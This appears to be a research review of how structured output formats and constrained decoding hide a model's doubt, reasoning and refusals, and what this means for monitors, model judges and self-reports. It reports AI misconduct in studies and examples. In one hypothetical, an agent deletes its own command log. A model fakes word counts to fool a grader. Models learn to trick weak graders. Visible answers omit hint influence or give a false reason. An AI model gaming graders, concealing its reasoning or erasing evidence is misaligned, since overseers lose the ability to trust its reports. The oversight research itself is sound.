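| Answer | Unsure model | Unsure model, masked | Informed model | Informed model, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2% | 67% | 66% | 67% |
| No | 1% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Cannot tell | 97% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

A program that stores only the masked probabilities can't distinguish these two models. They differ in Z, the share of probability on legal tokens before masking, which is 0.03 for the unsure model and 0.99 for the informed one. The share the mask removes, 1 − Z, may therefore signal doubt, and software can compute it without access to the right answer. Greedy decoding returns only "yes" in both cases, so its output omits even the 67%.

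The distortion measure in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, log(1/Z), distinguishes the two models, at 3.5 for the unsure one and 0.01 for the informed one. If the schema had a third value for "cannot tell", the mask would remove nothing and the program would receive the 97% directly.

Entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, is a less reliable guide because constrained decoding can lower or raise it. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026), a paper on recommending software services, reports that constrained decoding consistently lowers entropy, so the outputs look more certain. In the contract example, however, entropy rises from 0.22 to 0.92 bits. The model was nearly certain that it couldn't tell, but the mask removed that answer and left two others at two-to-one odds.

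### Other reasons for removed probability

The probability that a mask removes indicates doubt only if the blocked tokens express doubt. A yes/no mask also removes most of the probability when a model would have begun with "The answer is yes", which expresses no doubt.

*Repair, Not Improvement* measured the removed share for individual questions and checked whether it predicted when the mask would turn a correct abstention into a wrong answer. Small Qwen3 models had to pick one of ten tools or answer "None" if no tool fitted, and the mask always allowed "None". The removed share predicted little of this harm below about 0.48 but was a strong predictor above that. This analysis was exploratory, and the pattern varied by model. A larger removed share clearly went with more lost abstentions for the 4-billion-parameter model, but there was no clear link for the 0.6-billion-parameter one. Among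 the questions where the 4-billion-parameter model lost the most probability, the mask made 71% of correct abstentions wrong in English and 13% in Korean.

The same paper shows that prompt formatting can change the removed share enough to obscure what it indicates about a model's doubt. With plain text prompts, the median removed share was between 0.27 and 0.80, depending on the model and language. With the chat template that most applications use, it was between 0.85 and 1.00. Models often began their chat replies by repeating the cue "tool:", which the mask would have blocked. The two larger models abstained more accurately with the template, so the extra removed probability didn't reflect extra doubt.

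A model may also answer a different question from the one it was asked. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted forecasts. In one case, Qwen3 4B put almost all its probability on "A", its answer to the quoted question, and about five trillionths on the five numbers combined. Rescaling those five probabilities to sum to one still gave a normal-looking forecast.

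Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating the questions a reader got right from those the reader got wrong. When Guo and colleagues began the model's reply with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about", the score for separating the two groups rose from 0.49 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They recommend checking how much probability the model gives to the permitted answers, which they call option mass, and treat a median below one half as a warning.

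A score can still be useful when the option mass is low. Guo and colleagues also examined P(True), which shows a model its own answer and measures the probability that it would call the answer true. In the software library they tested, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of less than one ten-millionth, and the library's own score was at chance on one dataset and below chance on the other. Dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of both words raised the scores to 0.66 and 0.86, so even these tiny probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right.

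### What researchers do with the missing probability

As a quality check, *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) flags any result in which the valid answers visible through the API hold less than 90% of the probability, and excludes it from analyses that need the full distribution.

Others discard the missing probability. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses models to simulate how people in different countries would answer surveys. It takes the 20 most likely first tokens, keeps those that are answer letters and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. If none of the letters has a usable probability, it assigns every option the same probability, which a reader could mistake for an evenly divided population.

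Earlier models had this problem too. In *Look at the Text* (2024), a model refused all 895 questions in one category for safety reasons, but a test based only on answer letters still gave it an accuracy score. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat's written answer differed from its most likely answer letter on 51.4% of questions in a broad knowledge test. The model got 41.0% right when scored by its text and 34.9% when scored by the letter.

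A high share of probability on the permitted letters can also be misleading. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that starts "A possible answer could be C". The first token, "A", is a permitted letter, but here it is an article, and the answer the reply suggests is C.

Rescaling also affects how well calibrated a model appears. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found that rescaling alone changed their measure of calibration error by 0.149 on average. Two teams could therefore run the same model on the same questions and disagree about whether it is overconfident.

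### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Developers can get a confidence score by asking the model to write one in a field or by reading the probabilities of its tokens. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared the two approaches on eleven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models classified texts, including bank customers' requests, film reviews and factual claims, from five datasets with 3 to 151 labels each. None of the models reasoned before answering.

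To state their confidence, the models wrote JSON with a label and a confidence value, in either order and without a mask. The value was either a percentage or one of five phrases from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", which Cook and Song converted to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

To get token probabilities, they used a mask that allowed only the listed labels. Labels often take several tokens and can share a beginning, as "very positive" and "very negative" do, so the software arranges them in a tree. It multiplies the model's probabilities along each branch and rescales the results so that the label probabilities add up to one.

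The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so lower is better. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the confidence values are useless for finding errors. The table gives averages over nine of the models, excluding the two smallest Llamas.

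| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 72.4% | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Percentage in JSON, before the label | 71.9% | 0.618 | 0.217 |
| Percentage in JSON, after the label | 72.2% | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Phrase in JSON, before the label | 72.1% | 0.606 | 0.167 |
| Phrase in JSON, after the label | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| P(True), asked after a free answer | 72.4% | 0.741 | 0.227 |
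| Masked label probabilities, plain text | 72.3% | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Masked label probabilities, JSON | 71.3% | 0.760 | 0.222 |
| Masked letters instead of labels | 66.7% | 0.758 | 0.256 |

The mask barely changed accuracy, which fits the limit described earlier, since the models seldom wrote anything invalid. Gemma 4's rate of invalid output, for instance, was between 0.01% and 0.22%. Replacing the labels with letters lowered accuracy by about five points with or without the mask, so the letters caused the drop.

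Scores based on token probabilities were better at picking out wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77 compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for the other methods. The phrases had the lowest average calibration error. Stating confidence after the label worked better than stating it before, probably because a model that writes its confidence first is rating an answer it hasn't written yet.

Cook and Song never had a model state its confidence under a mask, so their results don't show whether enforcing a schema changes the number it gives. They also rescaled the label probabilities, which discards the removed share, and their method would therefore also report 67% in the contract example. Because their software recorded each token's probability before masking, they could test whether the removed share helps find errors that the rescaled scores miss.

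### Good calibration with poor ranking

The phrases can be better calibrated and worse at finding errors because the two measures use different information. Calibration depends on the size of the scores, and discrimination only on their order. Suppose a model labels 100 texts and gets 72 right. The made-up figures below show how two confidence scores might divide the same answers:

| Score | Higher-confidence group | Lower-confidence group | ECE | AUROC |
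|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated phrase | 80 answers at 80%, 60 right | 20 answers at 60%, 12 right | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Token probability | 60 answers at 99%, 54 right | 40 answers at 90%, 18 right | 0.23 | 0.77 |

The phrases are close to the true rates, but they hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer who checks the 20 answers in the lower-confidence group finds 8 of the 28 errors. The token probabilities are far too high, but a reviewer who uses them and checks the 40 answers in the lower-confidence group finds 22 of the errors.

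The token probabilities are also easier to correct. Someone with a set of answers marked right or wrong could replace 99% with 90% and 90% with 45%, which would reduce the ECE to zero without changing the AUROC. No relabeling of the phrases could fix their AUROC, because the model put most of its right and wrong answers in the same group. Cook and Song suggest temperature scaling, a standard correction that fits a single number to marked examples, but they didn't test it.

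The phrases may be well calibrated partly by luck. Cook and Song chose the percentages assigned to the phrases, and with "Very confident" set at 80%, a model that nearly always says it is well calibrated when it gets about 72% right. The phrases were also better calibrated only on average. Qwen3.5 9B with token probabilities had the lowest calibration error of any combination, 0.053, and an AUROC of 0.793.

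### Harder questions and different prompts

Stated confidence loses its calibration advantage on harder questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested small models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with ten options per question. The five main models got between 16% and 29% right, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Token probabilities had a lower calibration error than stated confidence for all five. On easier tests, the two methods had much closer calibration errors, and stated confidence was sometimes better.

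The calibration gap between stated confidence and token probabilities can also depend on language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the two methods on multiple-choice questions in English and several African languages. Calibration error was about equal in English, but in the African languages it was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. Token probabilities ranked answers better in both English and the African languages.

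Whether token probabilities outperform stated confidence depends on the text that precedes the answer when the probabilities are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) varied only this text, keeping each model's answer and stated confidence fixed. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 when measured after the bare question and 0.757 when measured after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. The change in text clearly reversed which method was better in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Cook and Song measured probabilities under the prompt that asked for the label, which helps explain why their token scores did so well.

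When a model states its confidence in free text, it can be hard to extract a number. With one wording of the prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract one from only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's confidence statements on a set of film reviews. A schema with a required numeric field would always produce a number, though not necessarily a better one.

### Confident answers without reasoning

A fixed format that leaves no room for reasoning can also make a model's confidence a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5 3B to decline questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a share price will rise. The test also included questions that the model could answer from the data it was shown, such as whether a displayed indicator was above a given value.

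One prompt let the model reason before answering, and all 288 responses contained reasoning. Another asked for only a decision and a probability inside answer tags, and none of the 288 responses contained reasoning, although nothing enforced the tags. On questions the model could answer from the data, it was right 95.8% of the time with reasoning and stated about 90% confidence. With the tags, seven trained versions gave 409 answers to such questions, with an average stated confidence of 84.0%. Only 57.2% of those answers were right, which is little better than guessing, since "yes" was the right answer to half of the questions.

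Aggarwal cautions that the 84% mostly reflects the training examples rather than a graded belief. Those examples contained only two probabilities, 90 for "yes" and 10 for "no", so the models learned to express near-certainty whatever the question, though they sometimes wrote 60 or 70. The experiment is better evidence that the format removed reasoning and lowered accuracy than that it inflated confidence, since stated confidence fell by about six points while accuracy fell by almost 39.

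Besides having tags, the tagged prompt offered a web search as a third choice and looked less like the training examples. Adding a reasoning field to the tagged format and changing nothing else would show how much of the loss came from the lack of space to reason.

### Confidence that doesn't guide the decision

Even a useful confidence score may have little influence on what the model does. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose a stated number of points and abstaining would score zero. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident (10 divided by 11). With a penalty of 100, the threshold is 99%.

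The models answered almost every question at every penalty, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 mini stated 67% confidence on average. Its score under high penalties, adjusted for the size of the penalty, was −0.54. When Wang and colleagues themselves applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence, the score rose to −0.09.

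Wang and colleagues conclude that the models often have information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The results on this test support only part of that conclusion. Calibration was very poor, with errors between 0.47 and 0.85. Even with the threshold applied, all ten models scored below zero, which is the score a program would get by abstaining every time.

### JSON and the most common answer

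When a question has many good answers, a format can change which one a model picks. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave models 31 prompts asking them to name things such as a tree, a color or a cheese. Each model answered each prompt four times in plain text and four times in JSON with a single field, `word`. The JSON format was requested but not enforced.

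Parikh measured variety by surprisal, or how unexpected an answer is. If a fraction p of the other models' answers match it, its surprisal is −log₂(p) bits. An answer matched by half of them has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one matched by an eighth has 3 bits. Parikh added a small correction so that an answer no other model gave doesn't have infinite surprisal.

Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in plain text to 1.58 in JSON, which means a typical answer went from matching about 29% of the other models' answers to matching about 33%. The effect was larger when the prompt was just "Pick a word": the share of "serendipity" answers rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

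In JSON, surprisal fell for 31 models and rose for 13. Only six of the changes were individually significant, all of them toward more common answers. DeepSeek V3.2 changed the most, from 2.63 to 1.32 bits. JSON could also give a model a new default answer. Claude Fable 5 always named cerulean as its color in JSON but never in plain text.

Enforcing the schema lowered surprisal little beyond the effect of requesting it. Among the 36 models that supported enforcement, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in plain text, 1.56 with the request and 1.53 with enforcement. Lee and colleagues similarly found that the request reduced accuracy more than the mask did. The small effect of enforcement is expected here because the schema allowed any string in the field, so the mask did not favor "oak" over "hornbeam", whereas the yes/no mask in the contract example removed the model's preferred answer.

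Parikh suspects that training models to use tools is the main cause, because XML had nearly the same effect as JSON, while YAML and CSV had no reliable effect overall. But YAML and CSV also made "serendipity" more common on "Pick a word", so it may also matter that data formats often appear with standard values in ordinary training text. Square brackets around the answer slightly increased variety. Parikh tried only one wording for each format.

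### Surveys, judgments and extraction

Reduced variety matters when the spread of answers is the result being measured. A company that uses models to simulate a survey may read 64% for one option as a strong public preference, when a prose version of the same question would have given 41%. Someone who asks several models to judge an essay will usually treat their agreement as evidence that the verdict is sound. If JSON makes the models favor the same default answer, some of that agreement comes from the format. Parikh asked models for words, not opinions or verdicts, so the size of the effect in surveys and judging is still unknown.

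Asking the same model again may not reveal the loss of variety in JSON. Parikh divided the number of different answers each model gave to a prompt by the number of attempts, and the average was 0.42 in plain text and 0.39 in JSON. Each model's own answers were only slightly less varied in JSON, so most of the loss came from different models giving more similar answers.

Extraction is different because the input determines the answer. If an invoice gives a total of $500, every model should return 500, and any variation is an error. Parikh groups classification with extraction, which is right when each text has one correct label. But when a film review is half praise and half complaint, disagreement between models can be the only sign that the label is uncertain, and a format that reduces the disagreement hides that uncertainty.

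## What follows for oversight that relies on parseable answers

People who oversee AI systems often work from labels and scores because they can't read everything the systems write. Some of these labels come from model judges, language models that grade other models' answers. Others come from monitors, which read the record of what an AI system did and flag conduct a person should check, or from classifiers, which sort text into a few fixed categories. Models also report on their own work, for example by stating whether they followed their instructions. A program usually reads these outputs, so any effect of format on reasoning, abstention and confidence can also affect oversight.

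A judge's verdicts can also shape the next model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the judge answers true or false to each item on a list of criteria. The reward for the model in training is the total weight of the criteria marked true, divided by the sum of all positive weights, so a judge that wrongly marks a criterion as met rewards the flaw. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

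### One transcript and two permitted labels

Suppose an AI agent moves a company's files to a new server. The user told it to clean up afterwards, and it deleted some temporary files and the log of its own commands. That could be ordinary tidying or a way of hiding a mistake, depending on whether the company requires agents to keep their logs, and the transcript doesn't include that information. A monitor must then return a JSON object with a single field, `verdict`, set to either "safe" or "unsafe".

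If the monitor could answer freely, it might put 70% of its probability on "unclear", 16% on "safe", 9% on "unsafe" and 5% on declining to assess the transcript. A mask that permits only the two labels rescales the 16% and 9% to 64% and 36%, much as in the earlier contract example, and greedy decoding returns "safe". Information can disappear at several points:

| What disappears | How | What the overseer sees |
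|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The format has no room for it, and the monitor doesn't think first | "safe" |
| Reasoning | The monitor writes it, but the software stores only the verdict | "safe" |
| Doubt | The schema has no label for it | "safe" |
| Refusal | The mask blocks it | "safe" |
| Refusal | Nothing enforces the format, so the program can't read the reply | An error that looks like a crash |

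When the overseer sees "safe", the record looks the same as one for an agent that only renamed a folder. If the monitor has a tool for looking up the company's policy on logs, an enforced schema may also stop it from calling the tool, as happened in Li and colleagues' agent system. If a second call converts a written assessment into a label, it can drop the caveat about the log.

### Judges that explain before they decide

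Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how judges behave without room to explain. Thirteen models compared six answers to each of 650 questions. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and should have reached the same verdict both times. The researchers measured the share of pairs for which the two verdicts differed. They also measured the smallest number of preferences that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, since a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has contradicted itself.

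In the main experiment, the judges explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave conflicting verdicts on 7.2% of the easy pairs, where six models of very different strength had written the answers, and on 25.0% of the hard pairs, where one model had written all six. Feng and colleagues then told the judges to give only the verdict. Most became less consistent on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, Qwen3 30B's score worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek V3 held steady or improved slightly.

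The result supports letting judges reason, especially weaker ones, but the experiment changed only the prompt and did not enforce an output format. It also measured consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that called every pair a tie would score perfectly on both consistency measures. Feng and colleagues did find that less consistent judges made more errors on two benchmarks with known answers, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. But this compares different models and doesn't show that any one model became less accurate when it stopped explaining its judgments.

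Zhang and colleagues found that judge models can be more accurate when they give a verdict before explaining it. They had two judges, Qwen2.5 3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decide whether medical and scientific answers met given criteria. The judges explained their verdicts beforehand, afterwards, or not at all. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models. Judges that explained afterwards were the most accurate in five of eight settings, and their verdicts also produced the best results in 12 of 16 comparisons when used to train other models. Judges that gave only a verdict were the most consistent over five identical calls.

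Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then base a wrong verdict on it. The benefit of giving the verdict first was clearest when the 3-billion-parameter judge supplied the training signal, which is consistent with this explanation. GPT-OSS-20B can reason before it writes any visible field, so the order of those fields may matter less for it.

Giving the verdict first also made the judges more likely to mark a criterion as met, whether or not the answer actually met it. If the criterion is "the agent stayed within its permissions", most overseers would rather wrongly fail an agent than wrongly pass one. In seven of eight settings, the explanation agreed with the verdict more often when the verdict came first. But text written to justify a decision should agree with it, so this doesn't show that the explanation gives the real reason for the verdict.

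Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, also compared the two orders, on judgments about harmful text, factual accuracy and similar topics. Verdict-first prompts did slightly worse on average, mostly with smaller models. The order mattered far less here than in the arithmetic tests. Checking an answer against one criterion probably takes few steps, but working out whether an agent hid something over hundreds of actions may take many, and none of these studies tested that kind of judgment.

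Recent models can do well in a fixed format when the task is a simple comparison. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judge in JSON whether 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam were correct. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low changed it very little. But the models were given the correct answers, so they had little to work out. Most of the reference labels also came from agreement among the models, so the accuracy figure partly measures agreement.

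The judges agreed much less on the 47 ambiguous answers. Two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed on 36.5% of them. The format had no label for doubt, so only someone who ran several judges could see that these cases were uncertain.

Asking for many verdicts at once causes a separate problem. When Zhang and colleagues' judges assessed all the criteria in a single call, accuracy fell in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge became more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) comes from Cleanlab, a company whose software looks for errors in structured output. It similarly reports that scoring every field of an output in one call worked much worse than scoring each field in a separate call. A monitor that fills in twenty flags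 in one JSON object may have the same weakness.

### Verdicts that software can't read

Free-text replies cause problems too, because software sometimes can't find the verdict in them. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare pairs of answers and reply with A, B or tie, along with any explanation. The software could parse almost all of Haiku's replies but failed on about 24% of Gemini's, which hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching a verdict.

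Ayyagari attributes this to the model repeating itself in a loop. The thinking budget was only 128 tokens, the lowest the model accepts, so 24% is not a typical failure rate. Ayyagari then enforced a schema with an explanation field followed by a verdict field, and the failures almost disappeared. In the full experiment, across four judges and three benchmarks, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid. The reason isn't certain, but Ayyagari suspects that constrained decoding also steered the model away from looping, because a loop inside the explanation field would still have reached the token limit.

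This is strong evidence for fixed formats in oversight, since the schema recovered nearly a quarter of one judge's verdicts and still allowed reasoning. The pilot results also suggest that enforcing the schema didn't create the instability Ayyagari was studying, because the judges had also changed their verdicts between identical free-text runs.

Missing verdicts bias a result if they are more common for some kinds of input than for others. Ayyagari found no sign that the failures clustered on particular prompts, so the 24% failure rate shows a risk of bias, not that bias occurred. Bias is more likely in Biskupski and Kleber's study, because some judges, particularly Llama 3.3 70B, occasionally refused to assess harmful text. These refusals were recorded as formatting errors, which made unreadable replies more common for harmful text than for other text.

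Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain misconduct. Its replies are unreadable for 40 of those 100 and for 45 of the other 900. It flags 48 of the 60 misconduct transcripts for which its replies are readable. A developer who drops the unreadable replies will calculate a detection rate of 80%, although the monitor caught only 48% of the misconduct. If a person checked the 85 transcripts with unreadable replies and recognized all the misconduct in them, the total caught would rise to 88.

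Choices about parsing can also hide the problem. Biskupski and Kleber weighted each topic's score by its number of usable outputs, so a topic on which a judge often refused would count less toward that judge's overall score. They also excluded models that produced valid JSON in fewer than 90% of test replies, but made their parser more tolerant to keep Gemini 1.5 Pro in the study. Content filters then forced them to drop three OpenAI reasoning models, so the study did not measure how those models judge harmful text.

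Some formatting errors were not refusals. GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral NeMo 12B sometimes answered `somewhat_similar` on a task that allowed only `similar` and `not_similar`. The software couldn't use this value, but it may have been a reasonable answer about two loosely related statements. A mask would have forced the models to choose one of the two allowed labels and removed the only sign of a middle case. Biskupski and Kleber didn't test a schema with a third label.

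Running the same judge again can reveal some of the uncertainty that a single label doesn't show. In Ayyagari's full experiment, two identical runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts on 4.9% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Among comparisons where the verdict ever changed, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Stability varied greatly between judges, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts. But a stable verdict can still be wrong, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

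### What the visible answer leaves out

Giving a model room to reason helps an overseer directly only if someone or something reads the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the thinking text and visible answers of 12 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or an answer supposedly taken from a stolen key. Young kept only the 10,506 cases in which the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested, then searched both texts for words connected with the hint.

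| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text and visible answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

By this measure, a monitor that read the visible answers would find a mention of the hint in 32.8% of cases, and one that read the thinking text would find it in 87.8%. A program that stored only the chosen letter would find it in none, so the loss can be larger than the headline figure of 55.4% for overseers who rely on parsed fields.

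Many visible answers were only a letter. On one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly reasoned that the right main bronchus is wider and more vertical than the left, so A was correct. It then noted that the answer key gave C, chose C, and wrote only "C" as its visible answer. GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 visible answers. At the other extreme, the hint appeared only in the thinking text in 19.6% of Qwen3.5 27B's cases.

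A bare letter omits the reason for the choice, but Young also found answers that gave a false reason. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking supported option B, but its visible answer justified option D, the one in the hint, with a medical mechanism that didn't appear in the thinking. The same could happen in a required explanation field, and a reader who saw only that field would have little reason to question it.

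Young didn't vary the output format, so these results don't show that JSON or constrained decoding causes the omissions. The word search could also exaggerate the omissions, because it looked for common words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can easily occur in thousands of tokens of thinking without referring to the hint. Some replies hit a token limit before they finished, which Young estimates could have added about three points at most. The model generates the thinking text too, so that text isn't a complete record of what caused the answer.

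Researchers could follow up by asking the same questions in three formats: an ordinary answer, a letter alone, and a schema with a field for anything in the prompt that influenced the choice. If the stolen key appeared in the extra field, a schema like this could recover information that ordinary answers omit.

### Asking a model to report its own failures

OpenAI has tried something similar, combining a fixed structure with training. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a report, called a confession, when a system message asks for one after its answer. The report must list every instruction and objective the answer should have met, assess whether the answer met each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgments. During training, a separate model scores the report for honesty. That score doesn't affect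 the reward for the original answer, so admitting a failure doesn't lower that reward.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which could fool an automatic grader. In its confession, it marked the word counts as an objective it had failed to meet.

OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehavior. The company defines this as the chance that the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess, so the share of misbehavior that goes unconfessed can be much higher. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of the trials, for instance, 4.4% of all trials would be 22% of the misbehavior.

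OpenAI also trained the answers and the confessions against a weak grader that the model could fool. The model learned to trick the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this with a programming task on which the model has a 10% chance of success if it tries to solve the task and a 50% chance if it tries to trick the grader. Tricking the grader therefore has a higher expected reward. But an honest confession is easy to write and easy to check, and if the grader accepts it more than half the time, confessing honestly has a higher expected reward than trying to trick the grader again.

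The argument is weaker when the failure is hard to see. Checking a model's report that nothing went wrong can take as much work as checking its original answer, so a grader may accept a false report. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. In those cases the report isn't a lie, but an overseer still misses the failure.

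The results depend at least partly on training. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to name the objective it had failed and less likely to say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. Neither post compares the structured report with an answer to the same question in ordinary prose, so the effect of the format remains unknown. Sethi and colleagues' status line reduced fabrication without any training, so it is better evidence that requiring a field can by itself lead a model to report honestly.

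A fixed list of questions also limits what a model will report. Barak and colleagues caution that a model may answer every question on the form honestly and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. In their tests of whether monitors could detect the influence of a hint or bias, monitors given the confession often did worse than those given the thinking text, though confessions helped in some cases. They regard confessions and thinking text as complementary. Confessions also worked when the model hadn't written any thinking text, which would matter if future models' reasoning became harder to read.

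Reports from models without this training are much less reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models descriptions of situations and asked how they would behave. The correlation between their predictions and their behavior was only 0.04, and they understated how often they would do something harmful. Asking the models to choose between two situations instead raised the correlation to 0.22, which is still weak. A confession is an easier task, because the model can reread the answer it has just written.

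Models can also admit to things they don't do. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B claimed to have four traits it hadn't been trained to have, including self-promotion and inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been accurate, since models invent citations without any special training. Still, the gap between the models means that developers can't interpret a "yes" in a field such as `broke_instructions` the same way for every model. They can measure how often a model admits to violations it didn't commit by requesting reports on work that contains none.

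*Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that training models to confess changes the same weights that produce their ordinary answers, which could in theory make those answers worse. Its own method trains honest reporting into a separate set of weights that stays off while the main model works.

### Five rules for the format of an oversight system

The evidence supports these rules to different degrees:

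| Rule | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Let the monitor reason before its verdict | Tested on judges, with mixed results | Feng and colleagues for, Zhang and colleagues partly against |
| Put an escape value in every closed list | Tested on other tasks, inferred for monitors | Usman's and Setiawan's tests |
| Log refusals separately from crashes | Inferred | Refusals that Biskupski and Kleber found among formatting errors |
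| Keep the raw text | Inferred | The omissions that Young found in visible answers |
| Test honesty in the deployed format | Inferred | Usman's comparison of one question in three formats |

For the server transcript, a better schema would let the monitor return this:

`{"reasoning": "The user asked for a cleanup, but the agent also deleted its command log. The transcript doesn't include the policy on logs.", "verdict": "insufficient_evidence", "missing": "Company policy on agent logs"}`

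**Reasoning before the verdict** is a sensible default for long transcripts, where the monitor has to connect many events. For a small model that checks one simple criterion, a developer should test both reasoning first and verdict first on labeled examples, and compare missed violations as well as overall accuracy. Feng and colleagues also found that contradictory verdicts fell by 16.1% when the judge wrote its criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair of answers, so written criteria may be worth adding to a monitor's prompt.

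Most of Usman's small models ignored the **escape value**, and Moon's models overused it. A developer who gives a monitor an option such as `insufficient_evidence` therefore needs to measure how often the monitor chooses it on transcripts that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Someone also has to review the cases where the monitor chooses it, or it will have the same effect as "safe". A numerical rating is a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues found that ratings from 0 to 10 were generally more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts, but they made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate in all four settings. A rating of 5 could also mean moderate harm or missing evidence.

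A monitor's log should distinguish a refusal from broken syntax, a reply cut off at the token limit, and a failure of the provider's service. Software can record the safety refusals that OpenAI and Anthropic flag, but when a model refuses in prose, another program or a person has to sort the unreadable replies. Developers should also count failures separately for each kind of transcript, since an overall failure rate of 2% could hide a rate of 40% on the transcripts that matter most. These studies didn't test whether such a log improves oversight, but the need for it follows from this arithmetic.

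The software should store the complete replies of both the monitor and the system it observes before any repair or conversion, along with any thinking text the provider returns. Young's results suggest that this would preserve many signs of influence that a parsed answer omits, though 11.8% of cases had no sign in either the reply or the thinking text. If the engine exposes token probabilities, the share of probability that the mask removed is also worth storing, because software can't reconstruct it from the verdict. But Goh and Mueller found token probabilities too overconfident and noisy for their error detector, so a developer should treat them only as a possible warning and check them against labeled cases.

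Testing a model's honesty in a chat window can mislead if the model will later work under a schema, as GPT-5.5's results in Usman's test show. The test should use the same fields, permitted values, token limit and enforcement as the working system. It should include transcripts with known misconduct, harmless ones that look suspicious, and ones with the deciding fact removed. Developers should repeat it after changing either the model or the serving engine, since the engine can also affect the results, as it did in Ray's experiments.
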